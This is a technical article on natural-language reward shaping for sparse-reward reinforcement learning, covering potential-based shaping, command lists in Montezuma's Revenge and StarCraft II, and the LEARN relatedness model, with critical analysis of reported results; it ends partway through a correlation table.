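# Natural language reward shaping for sparse-reward reinforcement learning

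## Sparse rewards and the idea of reward shaping

Natural language reward shaping is a method for speeding up reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so an untrained program that acts at random may practise for a long time without receiving one. Reward shaping adds further rewards along the way. Wiewiora's encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (2017) traces the technique to animal training. In the language-based version, the extra rewards come from an instruction such as "climb down the ladder", a description of a scene, or a person's narration of how to do the task.

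### How an agent learns

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the environment is in some *state* (in a video game, roughly what is on the screen). The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives each action a probability in every state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

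The agent aims to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones weighted less. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is usually just below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away adds about 0.37 to the return. The best policies are those with the highest expected return, and several can tie.

Most of the experiments on language and reward train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017. The agent plays for a while with its current policy. PPO then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse, with a cap on how far one update can move the policy. The agent then discards the old experience and plays again with the new policy. If every reward in a batch of play is zero, no action turns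 out better than another, so PPO has no basis for changing their probabilities.

Under a *sparse reward*, the task reward (the one the environment gives) is zero in almost every state. Designers choose such rewards because they are simple to write down. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) describe the usual pattern as a positive reward on reaching the goal and zero everywhere else. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out that every unsuccessful trajectory has the same return, so an agent that nearly reached the goal learns no more than one that never came close. Even after a first success, the agent has to work out which of its many actions were responsible.

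Suppose an agent is rewarded only after making ten correct choices in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Choosing at random, it succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in 1,050,000, so it should expect to need about a million attempts to see its first reward. With twenty choices, it would need about a trillion. If the agent also gets a small reward after each correct choice, it makes an average of three wrong guesses at each point before finding the right action, so it learns the whole sequence after about thirty failed attempts. This estimate generously assumes that a single reward is enough to make the agent's policy repeat the correct choice from then on.

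Real tasks are usually easier than this, because many different sequences of actions reach the goal, but the difficulty grows in the same way. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) measured this growth in a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent must pass through N states, and in each it can take one action that moves it forward or another that drops it off the cliff and back to the beginning. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward. When Salimans and Chen instead started the agent right beside the goal, and moved the starting point back each time it had mastered the remaining stretch, the learning time grew only with the square of N.

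### Montezuma's Revenge

The standard test of this difficulty is Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console. The player steers a figure through a series of rooms full of ladders, ropes, traps and enemies, and collects keys and treasure. The player gets no reward until the figure reaches a key in the first room. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, divide the route to the key into seven instructions. The figure has to descend a ladder, jump across to a rope and reach the right-hand side of the room, then take a second ladder down, walk back to the left, climb a last ladder and pick up the key. Walking off a platform or touching a skull on the way kills the figure.

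The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of getting past each obstacle, so it falls quickly as obstacles are added. As an illustration, an agent with a hypothetical one-in-ten chance of passing each of five obstacles would get the key one time in 100,000. Salimans and Chen put the actual rate at about one reward per half a million random steps.

Long training does not necessarily make up for a rate that low. Kaplan and colleagues ran A3C, a leading algorithm of the time, on the game for 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, and by the end it consistently scored 0. Most of the actions it had settled on led to almost immediate death. By a rough estimate, purely random play of that length should have found the key at least a hundred times. Either the agent's policy moved away from random play before it found many rewards, or a hundred successes among so many failures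 were too few to learn from.

Methods without language have since done far better. Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points in 2018 by letting the agent practise from successive moments in one recorded human game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) reports the best results so far without domain-specific knowledge, using a search that resets the game to promising and unfamiliar states. It also finds that novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching something it has rarely met, remain limited in this game.

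### Two ways to add reward

Reward shaping keeps the task reward R and adds a second term F, the *shaping reward*. The agent trains on R + F, but the researcher still judges it on R alone, as Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. This makes shaping difficult, because an agent that has become very good at collecting R + F may be poor at collecting R.

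F comes in two main forms. The simpler is a bonus for an event: whenever a certain thing happens, such as the figure reaching the rope, the agent gets a fixed extra amount. The other form starts from a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a score for how promising it is, and pays the agent for the change in the score. For a move from state s to state s', the potential-based shaping reward is

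F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Moves to more promising states generally earn something, and moves back cost something.

A well-known failure shows why the penalty for moving back matters. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it rode towards the goal, but riding away again cost it nothing. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it was rewarded on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and not punished on the other half.

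Klassen (2016) gives a small example of how reward shaping can go wrong in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Four states in a row lead to a goal. Each move between them has a reward of -1, and the last move, into the goal, has a reward of 100. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move. Moving forward now earns 2 and moving back still earns -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this loop forever than by reaching the goal, however large the finite reward there.

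Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, endless laps in this example are worth about 51 and the direct ride to the goal about 103, so the direct ride is still better. With γ = 0.999, the laps are worth about 501 and the direct ride about 106. A designer who tested the bonus only with γ = 0.99 would have found nothing wrong with it. Many event bonuses are harmless, but whether a given one is depends on all the other numbers in the problem.

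Klassen fixes this by giving the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3. A lap therefore has a total reward of -2, the same as without the shaping reward.

### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the repair works for any function Φ of the state. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property called *policy invariance*. They also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy come out best, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

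The first half takes only a few lines to derive, and Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give it in its short form. Take an endless trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with task rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Write out the return with the shaping reward included:

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁). The second contributes −γΦ(s₁), once its discount multiplies it out, and the two cancel. In the same way the +γ²Φ(s₂) of the second bracket cancels against the third. After n steps only the two ends of the chain remain:

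shaped return = task return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Since γ is below 1, γⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and if the potential is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does too. The shaped return then equals the task return minus Φ(s₀). The agent has no influence over where it starts, so this subtraction is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. This is also true in random environments, because the identity holds along every trajectory and therefore on average.

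Jenner and colleagues compare this to potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to move between two places depends on their heights and not on the path. The comparison also explains the bicycle example, because riding in a circle brings the agent back to the same height. Discounting makes the comparison slightly inexact, and Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. A move from s to s' and back adds up to −(1 − γ²)Φ(s), which is small but not zero. The sum over an endless trajectory is still −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the agent cannot gain by looping. When episodes end, the argument also needs a condition on the potential of the final state, which Grześ (2017) worked out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

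Policy invariance does not guarantee *sample efficiency*, which is how quickly the agent learns, and a misleading potential can make learning slower than no shaping at all. Even a good potential may not help if the agent's initial estimates are poorly chosen. The ideal potential of a state would be the best return obtainable from it, because every optimal move then has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other move a negative one. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent this ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. When the agent initially estimated the value of every action as 1, or as −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With an initial estimate of 0.01, it learned a good route quickly and kept to it. The agent that started at 1 had to try every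 action in every square before its estimates came down, while the one that started at −1 could settle on whichever poor action it tried first.

### Why take the reward from language

The designer still has to choose an event and build a detector for it, or define a potential that scores every state the agent might enter, most of which the designer has never seen. Müller and Kudenko (2026) write that defining a potential by hand takes expert knowledge and a good deal of engineering.

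Language is attractive because almost anyone can use it to instruct an agent, including people who could not write a reward function. LEARN, a system by Goyal and colleagues, turns instructions such as "jump over the skull while going to the left" into shaping rewards. A sentence also applies to far more situations than a line of code that names a position on the screen. "Climb down the ladder" applies to every ladder in every room of Montezuma's Revenge, and to every point on each ladder. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately worded their commands to carry over from one room to another.

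The same looseness causes problems, which Goyal and colleagues describe. One is *grounding*, the link between words and the things they refer to. To use the instruction "jump over the snake", a system has to connect "snake" with a certain patch of pixels and "jump" with a certain button, and the sentence doesn't specify these links. Instructions are also *incomplete*. The agent may need to walk up to the snake first, which a human listener would take for granted. A system that rewards only jumping would give the agent nothing for the walk, and might reward it for jumping on the spot.

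Another problem is *ambiguity*, along with variation in how people phrase instructions. People use different words for the same action, such as "jump" and "hop". Some descriptions end at the snake, while others include the ladder after it. Some people spell out each obstacle and ladder, and others just write "collect the key". That last instruction is a good one, but a bonus for fulfilling it would arrive at the same moment as the game's own first reward, so it would not help the agent.

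## Lists of commands as checkpoints in Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft II

A bonus for "collect the key" comes too late to help, but a person can break the instruction into smaller steps and attach a bonus to each. Kaplan and colleagues did this in Montezuma's Revenge, and describe their agent as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to learn Atari games with the help of English instructions. A person writes an ordered list of commands, and the agent gets a small bonus for completing each one before it moves on to the next. Their full list has 60 entries covering eight rooms, with 21 for the first room. It uses only 18 different commands, such as "go to the left side of the room" and "use the key".

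Because the agent only moves down the list, it can't collect the same bonus repeatedly, as it could in Klassen's example of the four states. The order also makes up for vague wording. "Climb down the ladder" appears three times in the first room's list without any mention of which ladder, so the commands before it have to bring the agent to the right one. Later systems kept the procedure. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), for example, a pointer moves through the instructions one sentence at a time.

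### Matching commands to the screen

To give the bonuses, the system needs an automatic test of whether the agent has completed a command. Kaplan and colleagues trained a neural network for this. One branch turns two consecutive frames, which together contain information about movement, into an *embedding*, a summary made of ten numbers. The other branch turns the words of the command, taken in order, into a second embedding of the same size. The network then computes the dot product of the two embeddings by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, the command counts as completed. Training raises the dot product for commands that fit the frames and lowers it for commands that don't.

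Kaplan and colleagues tested how much word order mattered in Breakout, a simpler game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A network that ignored word order did barely better than guessing from how often each sentence was true. This is unsurprising, since many sentences gave the position of one object relative to the other, and swapping "ball" and "paddle" in such a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps the same words. Networks that used word order were wrong about 4% of the time.

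The network also needed frames labeled with the commands they fulfilled, and no such dataset existed for Montezuma's Revenge. Kaplan and colleagues played through the game several times and saved the frames. To label each run of frames, they reused template-matching code from an earlier experiment, which finds objects by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures of them. This gave them 15,000 frames for training and 3,000 from a separate playthrough for validation.

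So before training the network, Kaplan and colleagues already had code that could detect when the agent had completed a command. In this game, that code could have awarded the bonuses without the network. The network is an improvement only if it works where the code doesn't, or if the agent can use the embeddings for something else.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the network could handle an unfamiliar room. They retrained it without any frames from the second room, but kept all 18 commands in the training data, then measured its errors on the validation playthrough, which included that room. The overall error was tiny, and marginally lower than when the network had trained on every room. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they gave no separate error rate for the second room, and accurate results in the other rooms could hide mistakes there. The correct answers for the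 second room also came from the template-matching code, so the network had not gone beyond what the code could do.

### Scores with and without commands

The agent learned with the A3C algorithm, which had consistently scored 0 on this game without commands. Besides the bonuses, it received embeddings of the current command and the current frames as extra inputs, so its policy could depend on what it was supposed to do next. After 10 million frames it scored 500, while seven other algorithms scored between 0 and 76.4 with the same amount of training. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the best agent then on the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their agent had help that the others lacked. They don't report the size of the bonus or how many training runs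 the scores come from.

In a preliminary run without language, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching locations they had picked by hand in the first room. The agent reached a mean score of 400 and consistently got out of the room. This suggests that most of the improvement from 0 to 500 required knowledge of the route but not language. The score of 3,500 is harder to attribute because the commands covered eight rooms and the hand-picked locations covered only one. To separate the effect of language from that of knowing the route, Kaplan and colleagues would have had to mark locations in all eight rooms and train for just as long.

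Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, came close to that experiment a year later. They took a single video of a person playing the game and made every sixteenth frame a checkpoint. To recognise checkpoints despite differences in colour and picture size, they trained a network on three other videos to estimate how far apart in time two frames were, or a frame and a snippet of sound. The agent received a reward of 0.5 whenever its own screen matched one of the next two checkpoints closely enough. It scored about 37,200 with these rewards alone and about 58,200 with the game's own rewards added. An average human player scores about 4,700, and the same algorithm without checkpoints scored nothing. These results show that ordered checkpoints can take an agent far through the game without language. But comparing them with Kaplan's doesn't show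 whether using language lowers the score, because Aytar and colleagues also used a newer algorithm and far more closely spaced checkpoints.

Novelty bonuses were also competitive at the time. Kaplan and colleagues note that an agent with a novelty bonus and no list of commands explored as deep into the rooms in 10 million frames as their own agent did. They also report that its best run scored 6,600 after 100 million frames.

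The bonuses can also hurt performance if they continue for too long. In Breakout, Kaplan and colleagues rewarded their agent whenever the paddle was under the ball and penalised it for losing a life, again through code rather than language. After 12,000 rounds of training, the agent scored more than 120 points, over three times as much as ordinary A3C. By 36,000 rounds ordinary A3C had caught up, and by 100,000 it was ahead. One likely reason, according to Kaplan and colleagues, is that following the ball is less useful later in the game, when the ball moves faster than the paddle can. A list of commands is less prone to this problem, because the bonus for each command ends once the agent has completed it.

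### Building marines in StarCraft II

A team at the US Army Research Laboratory applied the method to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and train armies. They used a small practice task called BuildMarines, in which the agent gets a reward for each marine (a basic soldier) it trains within a time limit. It must first build supply depots, which raise the number of units it may have, and then barracks. In *StarCraft II* (2017), which introduced the task, the best trained agent averaged 6 marines after 600 million steps. The best of many randomly initialised networks produced 8, and two human players averaged 138 and 133.

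The team guided its agent with five commands: "select a worker unit", "build a supply depot", "build the marine barracks", "click on the barracks" and "train a marine unit". Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States for Narration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe the network that connects these commands to the game. It turns the command into 256 numbers and the state of the game into another 256, and treats both as points in the same space. Training brings a command close to the states that fulfil it and moves it away from the others, by minimising the average of

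(d − y)²,

where d is the distance between the two points, and y is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a mismatched one. (A further term keeps the network's weights small.) A distance below 0.5, halfway between the two targets, counts as a match.

As in Montezuma's Revenge, the labels came from hand-written rules. Waytowich and colleagues let an agent play at random and applied a rule for each command. A state matched "build a supply depot", for example, if the number of pixels showing supply depots had gone up. They assembled 50,000 matching pairs of commands and states, 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that fitted none of the commands. The network was right on 95.6% of the training samples but only 80.4% of the test samples. Since matches made up a third of the data, always answering "no match" would have been right about 67% of the time.

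In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) then used this network to train an agent. At each step, the system measures the distance between the current state and the current command. If the distance is below the threshold, the agent gets a bonus and moves on to the next command. The agent gets nothing for moving closer without crossing the threshold, so the bonus still rewards an event rather than gradual progress. As in Kaplan's system, the agent also receives both embeddings as inputs.

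Waytowich and colleagues trained two more agents for comparison. One had hand-made shaping, with bonuses that came directly from the rules that had labelled the network's training data, and the other had no shaping. All three agents trained with A3C for 90 million steps, using only the actions the task requires. The unshaped agent made 10 to 12 marines per game early on, then fell to about 5. The agent with hand-made shaping reached 30 to 35 within the first 10 million steps and stayed there. The agent with commands reached 25 to 30 in that time, but it kept improving and overtook the agent with hand-made shaping after about 70 million steps.

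Waytowich and colleagues conclude that shaping through language did better than traditional shaping, but the experiment doesn't establish that the language-based *reward* was better, because the two agents also had different inputs. The agent with commands received the current command and information about how the game state compared with it, while the agent with hand-made shaping had no input about its current subtask. This difference may entirely explain the late lead of the agent with commands. Its rewards were probably less accurate than the hand-made ones, since the network learned them from the hand-written rules and made mistakes on a fifth of the test samples. This might explain its slower start. By far the largest difference was between having checkpoints and not having them, and hand-written code was enough to produce it.

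Thirty marines is also a modest result for this task. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two agents without language or shaping averaged 123 and 120 marines, even though they could choose from the full set of actions. They trained for 10 billion steps, about 110 times as many as Waytowich's agents. The checkpoints therefore helped the agent learn sooner but were not necessary for learning the task, and neither shaped agent came near the 2018 scores.

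### New wordings

Language has a clearer advantage over a fixed set of rules if the system can handle sentences it did not train on. Waytowich and colleagues tested this by rewording all five commands and training a new agent with them, without retraining the network that matched commands to states. The agent averaged about 25 to 30 marines, fewer than with the original wording but far more than with no shaping.

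The new wordings were very close to the old ones. "Build" became "construct" in two commands, "select" became "choose", "train" became "prepare", and "click on the barracks" became "left click the barracks". The nouns all stayed the same. With only five commands, "supply depot" is enough to identify the right one, whatever the verb. Even so, the network placed "choose a worker unit" in an ambiguous region between the groups of states. The network tolerated some synonyms in this test, but a player's own description of how to build an army would be much harder to match.

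### What the sentences contribute

Code could have supplied the bonuses in both games, so the sentences have to be useful in some other way, possibly as an input to the policy. Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARM-FM* with *reward machines*. A reward machine is a diagram of stages in which certain events move the agent from one stage to another and may carry a reward. A list of commands is the simplest case, a single chain of stages. In *ARM-FM*, each stage also has a written instruction, and the policy receives the instruction's embedding.

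Creus Castanver and colleagues trained agents on up to ten grid-world tasks at once, with the bonuses, the instruction embeddings, both or neither. With the embeddings alone, performance fell quickly as they added tasks. With the bonuses alone, the agent could learn but struggled because it didn't know which stage it was in. With both, it still performed well on ten tasks. None of these agents received a plain stage number instead of the sentence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the words' meaning helped beyond identifying the current stage. In another test, though, an agent solved a new task without further training because the task combined familiar steps, such as "pick up a blue key", and an arbitrary stage number would not have carried over so easily.

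Sentences could also spare people the work of programming the checkpoints, but Kaplan's and Waytowich's teams both still had to program a detector for every command before they could train a network to replace it. *Mind-Studio* (2026) still uses hand-written checks. It divides the start of Montezuma's Revenge into eight ordered milestones and tests each with a Python function. The first function checks whether the figure is within 8 pixels of the foot of the ladder.

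ARM-FM uses a language model for most of this work. GPT-4o wrote the stages, the code that detects each event and the size of each bonus from a description and a picture of the task. Its output needed no human correction for a Minecraft-like world where the agent must gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. PPO consistently completed the whole sequence with these bonuses but made minimal progress without them.

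Other tasks needed a person's help. In one, GPT-4o's first design didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up. After human feedback, GPT-4o added a transition back to the earlier stage, with a penalty of 0.1 that cancelled the bonus for picking up the key, much like Klassen's repair. In another, it had defined too few intermediate rewards. In a set of robot tasks, the stages were right but the bonuses were badly sized. For example, the robot learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination. A person had to rescale the rewards.

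*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the detection code. It uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to decide from the agent's images which events have happened. This brings back a weakness of Kaplan's design. If the detector wrongly reports a command as completed, the agent moves on too early and cannot go back. With a detector that handles each command correctly 99% of the time, an agent would get through a list of 60 without such an error in only about 55% of attempts.

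The system of Parac and colleagues tracks the probability that the agent is at each stage of the task, and rewards the agent according to changes in the total reward it has probably earned. It also uses knowledge of which events must happen before others. For example, if a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken report of an open drawer does not complete the task while the drawer is still locked. The system succeeded more often than earlier rewards from vision-language models in all three test settings (a grid world, a robot arm and collecting objects in 3D). It still needs some correctly labelled examples to estimate how often the model is wrong about each event.

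## LEARN: rewarding actions that match an instruction

LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) accepts any English sentence, whereas Kaplan's and Waytowich's agents could only take commands from a short fixed list. Goyal and colleagues trained it on ordinary people's descriptions of short clips of Montezuma's Revenge. It is a *relatedness model*, a network that judges whether a stretch of behaviour matches a sentence, and it uses only how often the agent has taken each action, not the image on the screen. If the instruction is "jump over the skull while going to the left", the agent should earn more shaping reward as left and jump make up a larger share of its actions.

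LEARN can reward the agent at every step, not just when it completes a command, because its estimate of how related the agent's actions are to the instruction changes as the agent plays. The network first learns from the descriptions, then supplies shaping rewards while an agent learns a new task with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO.

### The descriptions

The data came from 20 recordings of people playing the game, part of the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset. Goyal and colleagues took 2,708 three-second clips from these recordings, about two and a quarter hours of play. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to describe what happened in each clip. After a light clean-up, they had 6,870 descriptions, about 2.5 per clip.

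The quality of the instructions varied widely. A random sample of 20 includes clear ones, such as "go right and climb up the ladder", but also "ladder dwon and running this away" and the single word "wait". Goyal and colleagues did not correct the spelling mistakes and broken sentences because that would have taken a lot of manual work.

The first level of the game has 24 rooms, which all draw on the same set of objects but have different layouts. Training used clips from 14 of the rooms, and the other 10 were for validation and the agent's tasks. The network doesn't see the screen, so the unfamiliar layouts don't make validation harder, but the validation clips do have new descriptions and new mixtures of actions.

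### Counting actions

LEARN represents behaviour as an *action-frequency vector*, which lists the fraction of time steps the agent spent on each action. The game has 18 actions, but eight make up more than 99% of the training data: doing nothing, jump, up, right, left, down, jump-right and jump-left. In an example from Goyal and colleagues' talk slides, an agent that has taken one step left has a vector with 1 for left and 0 for every other action. A step up changes this to 0.5 for left and 0.5 for up, and a second step up changes it to about 0.33 for left and 0.67 for up.

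To make a training example, Goyal and colleagues picked two random moments in a clip and counted the actions between them to form a vector. Because a single clip can supply many vectors, a few thousand descriptions yielded 160,000 training pairs and 40,000 validation pairs. A positive pair combines a vector with a description of the clip it came from. For negative pairs, they either kept the vector and picked another description at random, or kept the description and generated a random vector.

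Some of the resulting labels must be wrong. If a clip's description is "go left" and the random replacement is "run all the way to the left", the pair is labeled negative even though the new sentence fits. A pair can also be labeled positive when the description doesn't fit. One worker wrote "move right and jump over green creature then go down the ladder", but a random piece of that clip might show only the walk to the right. Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, put LEARN's accuracy at around 82%, so some of its apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

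### The classifier

One branch of the network passes the action-frequency vector through three layers, and another turns the sentence into a vector of its own. Goyal and colleagues tried three versions of the language branch, which differ in how much they know about English at the start:

- InferSent is a ready-made encoder that turns a whole sentence into 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts only a final layer that shortens this list.
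- GloVe provides a ready-made list of 50 numbers for each word, and a recurrent network, which processes the words in order, learns to combine them.
- The last version has the same recurrent network but starts with random numbers for every word, so it has to learn all its vocabulary from the descriptions of the game.

The network joins the two vectors, passes them through more layers and outputs the probability p_R that the actions and the sentence are RELATED and the probability p_U = 1 − p_R that they are UNRELATED. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The value of −log(p) is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the average most.

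The network receives the actions as numbered positions in the list, without names. It has to learn from the pairs that descriptions containing "left" tend to go with a high value in one position. This is a very limited form of grounding, since it links words to buttons but not to anything on the screen.

### From a probability to a reward

While the agent plays, the system keeps a running action-frequency vector for everything the agent has done so far in the episode. After t steps this vector is fₜ, and its potential is

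Φ(fₜ) = p_R(fₜ) − p_U(fₜ).

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as 2p_R − 1. It runs from −1, when the network is sure that the actions don't match the instruction, to 1, when it is sure that they do. The shaping reward is the discounted change in potential,

F = γΦ(fₜ) − Φ(fₜ₋₁),

and the agent trains on R + λF, where λ is a weight that sets how much the language counts.

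Suppose the instruction is "go left and jump", and the agent's first ten actions are left, left, right, left, left, jump, left, nothing, left and jump-left. Six of the ten are left, and there is one each of right, jump, nothing and jump-left. The vector after ten steps is therefore

| Nothing | Jump | Up | Right | Left | Down | Jump-right | Jump-left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

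One step earlier, left had 0.67, jump-left had 0, and jump, right and nothing had 0.11 each. Now suppose, for illustration, that the final jump to the left raises p_R from 0.70 to 0.75. The potential rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and with γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is

0.99 × 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.095.

If the agent had gone right instead and p_R had fallen to 0.65, the potential would have dropped to 0.30 and the shaping reward would have been −0.103. If p_R had stayed at 0.70, the shaping reward would have been −0.004 because of the discount.

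An agent that only presses left has the same vector after every step, so it earns no more shaping reward after the first step. Goyal and colleagues prove that optimal policies remain optimal with this reward added.

Because the agent's action vector averages over the whole episode, later actions change it less. The second action can change an action's share by 50 percentage points, but the hundredth can change it by at most one. The largest shaping rewards therefore come near the start, unless the network is very sensitive to small differences. If an agent goes left for 50 steps and then climbs down a ladder for five, down makes up only 9% of its actions, even if the ladder was half of the instruction. The network also trained on pieces of three-second clips, whereas the agent's vector may cover a much longer stretch of play.

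### Fifteen short tasks

Goyal and colleagues defined 15 short tasks rather than using the full game. In each, the agent had to get from a fixed starting position to a fixed goal, dealing with objects on the way. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The results therefore can't be compared with Kaplan's scores, which are points in the game itself.

For each task, Goyal and colleagues produced a reference trajectory that reached the goal and had Mechanical Turk workers write three descriptions of it. The agent was given one of the descriptions but never the trajectory. Descriptions of the same task could include different details. Two examples on the slides mention a ladder after the jump for a coin or bonus, while another ends with "go to the right".

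Because the instructions came from people who had just seen a successful attempt, they probably match the necessary button presses more closely than instructions from someone who knew only the goal. The experiment also had no agent whose shaping reward came directly from the action frequencies of the reference trajectory. Such an agent would have shown how much of the benefit came from knowing the right mix of actions, and how much was lost by conveying that mix in a sentence.

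Each agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps. Each task had 10 training runs without language, from different random starting networks, and 30 with language, 10 for each of the three descriptions. The 15 tasks took 600 runs in total, not counting those needed to choose the language branch and the weight λ.

Goyal and colleagues chose the best settings for each task using the other 14 tasks, so a task's own results did not affect the choice of its settings. They ranked the settings within each task and averaged the ranks, because some tasks were so much easier than others that a plain average of the scores would have mostly reflected differences in difficulty.

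### How much faster the agents learned

Without language, the agents completed their task an average of 903 times during the 500,000 steps. Agents given LEARN's rewards reached that average after 358,464 steps and finished with 1,529 completions.

Goyal and colleagues describe this as a 30% speed-up and a 60% improvement, but 358,464 steps are 28% fewer than 500,000, and 1,529 is 69% more than 903. The paper's abstract also gives 60%, and Goyal repeated both figures in a 2021 dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*.

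Both percentages compare the number of successful episodes within 500,000 steps, not the success rate. An agent that finds a shorter route fits more episodes into those steps, so its count can rise even if it succeeds on the same share of attempts. The count is a reasonable measure of efficiency, but "60% more often" doesn't mean that the agent failed 60% less often.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Cao and colleagues used the same 15 tasks, and their graphs show almost 12,000 successes on task 4 with LEARN's rewards and about 6,000 without. On task 6, there were only about 90 successes with LEARN's rewards. At 12,000 successes in 500,000 steps, successful runs through task 4 averaged about 42 steps at most.

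By these figures, task 4 adds about 400 to the average gain of 626 successes. Without it, the gain across the other 14 tasks would be about 45% instead of 69%. Task 6 barely affects the average, although agents most need help on harder tasks. The average therefore mainly reflects how LEARN performed on the easiest tasks.

The comparisons within each task are more informative. Goyal and colleagues plotted the number of successes so far against the number of steps and measured the area under this curve, which is larger when the successes start earlier. They compared the 30 runs with language to the 10 runs without, using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the spread between runs would explain. Language increased the area on 11 tasks, reduced it on one and made no significant difference on three. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless reward would produce on average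 fewer than one significant result in 15 tests, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 improvements.

The test treats the 30 runs as independent, but groups of 10 shared the same description, so an unusually good or bad description would affect all 10. Three descriptions also give little evidence of how the method would do with a fourth. The evidence that these 45 descriptions helped overall is stronger than the evidence that they helped on any single task.

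After training, Goyal and colleagues tested each policy for another 10,000 steps without further learning. The policies trained with language completed the task significantly more often on 8 of the 15 tasks, with no significant difference on the other 7. On average, they had more than twice as many successes. The training was short, so the agents without language might have caught up if they had trained for longer.

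LEARN's baseline was plain PPO, which has no special exploration method. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that weak baselines of this kind explain much of the reported success of language rewards. In their experiments on three rooms of the game, plain PPO always failed, while PPO with a novelty bonus succeeded in every run without any language. They trained for up to 20 million frames and did not test LEARN itself, so it is unclear whether LEARN would have beaten a novelty bonus in 500,000 steps. Plain PPO's failure in their experiments also suggests that LEARN's tasks were fairly easy, since plain PPO completed those tasks 903 times on average.

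### Right and wrong links between words and actions

To check whether the rewards followed the instructions, Goyal and colleagues measured how each action's share of the vector moved with LEARN's prediction during training. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the prediction always rises with the action's share, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent relation. The coefficients for five of the actions, averaged over 10 runs, were as follows:

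| Task and description | Left | Right | Down | Jump | Jump-left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: "climb down the ladder" | −0.55 | −0.61 | 0.07 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
| 6: "go to the left and then go down the ladder" | 0.28 | −0.31 | 0.36 | −0.26 | −0.04 |
| 6: "move to the left and go under the skulls" | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.63 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| 14: "Jump once then down" | 0.51 | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
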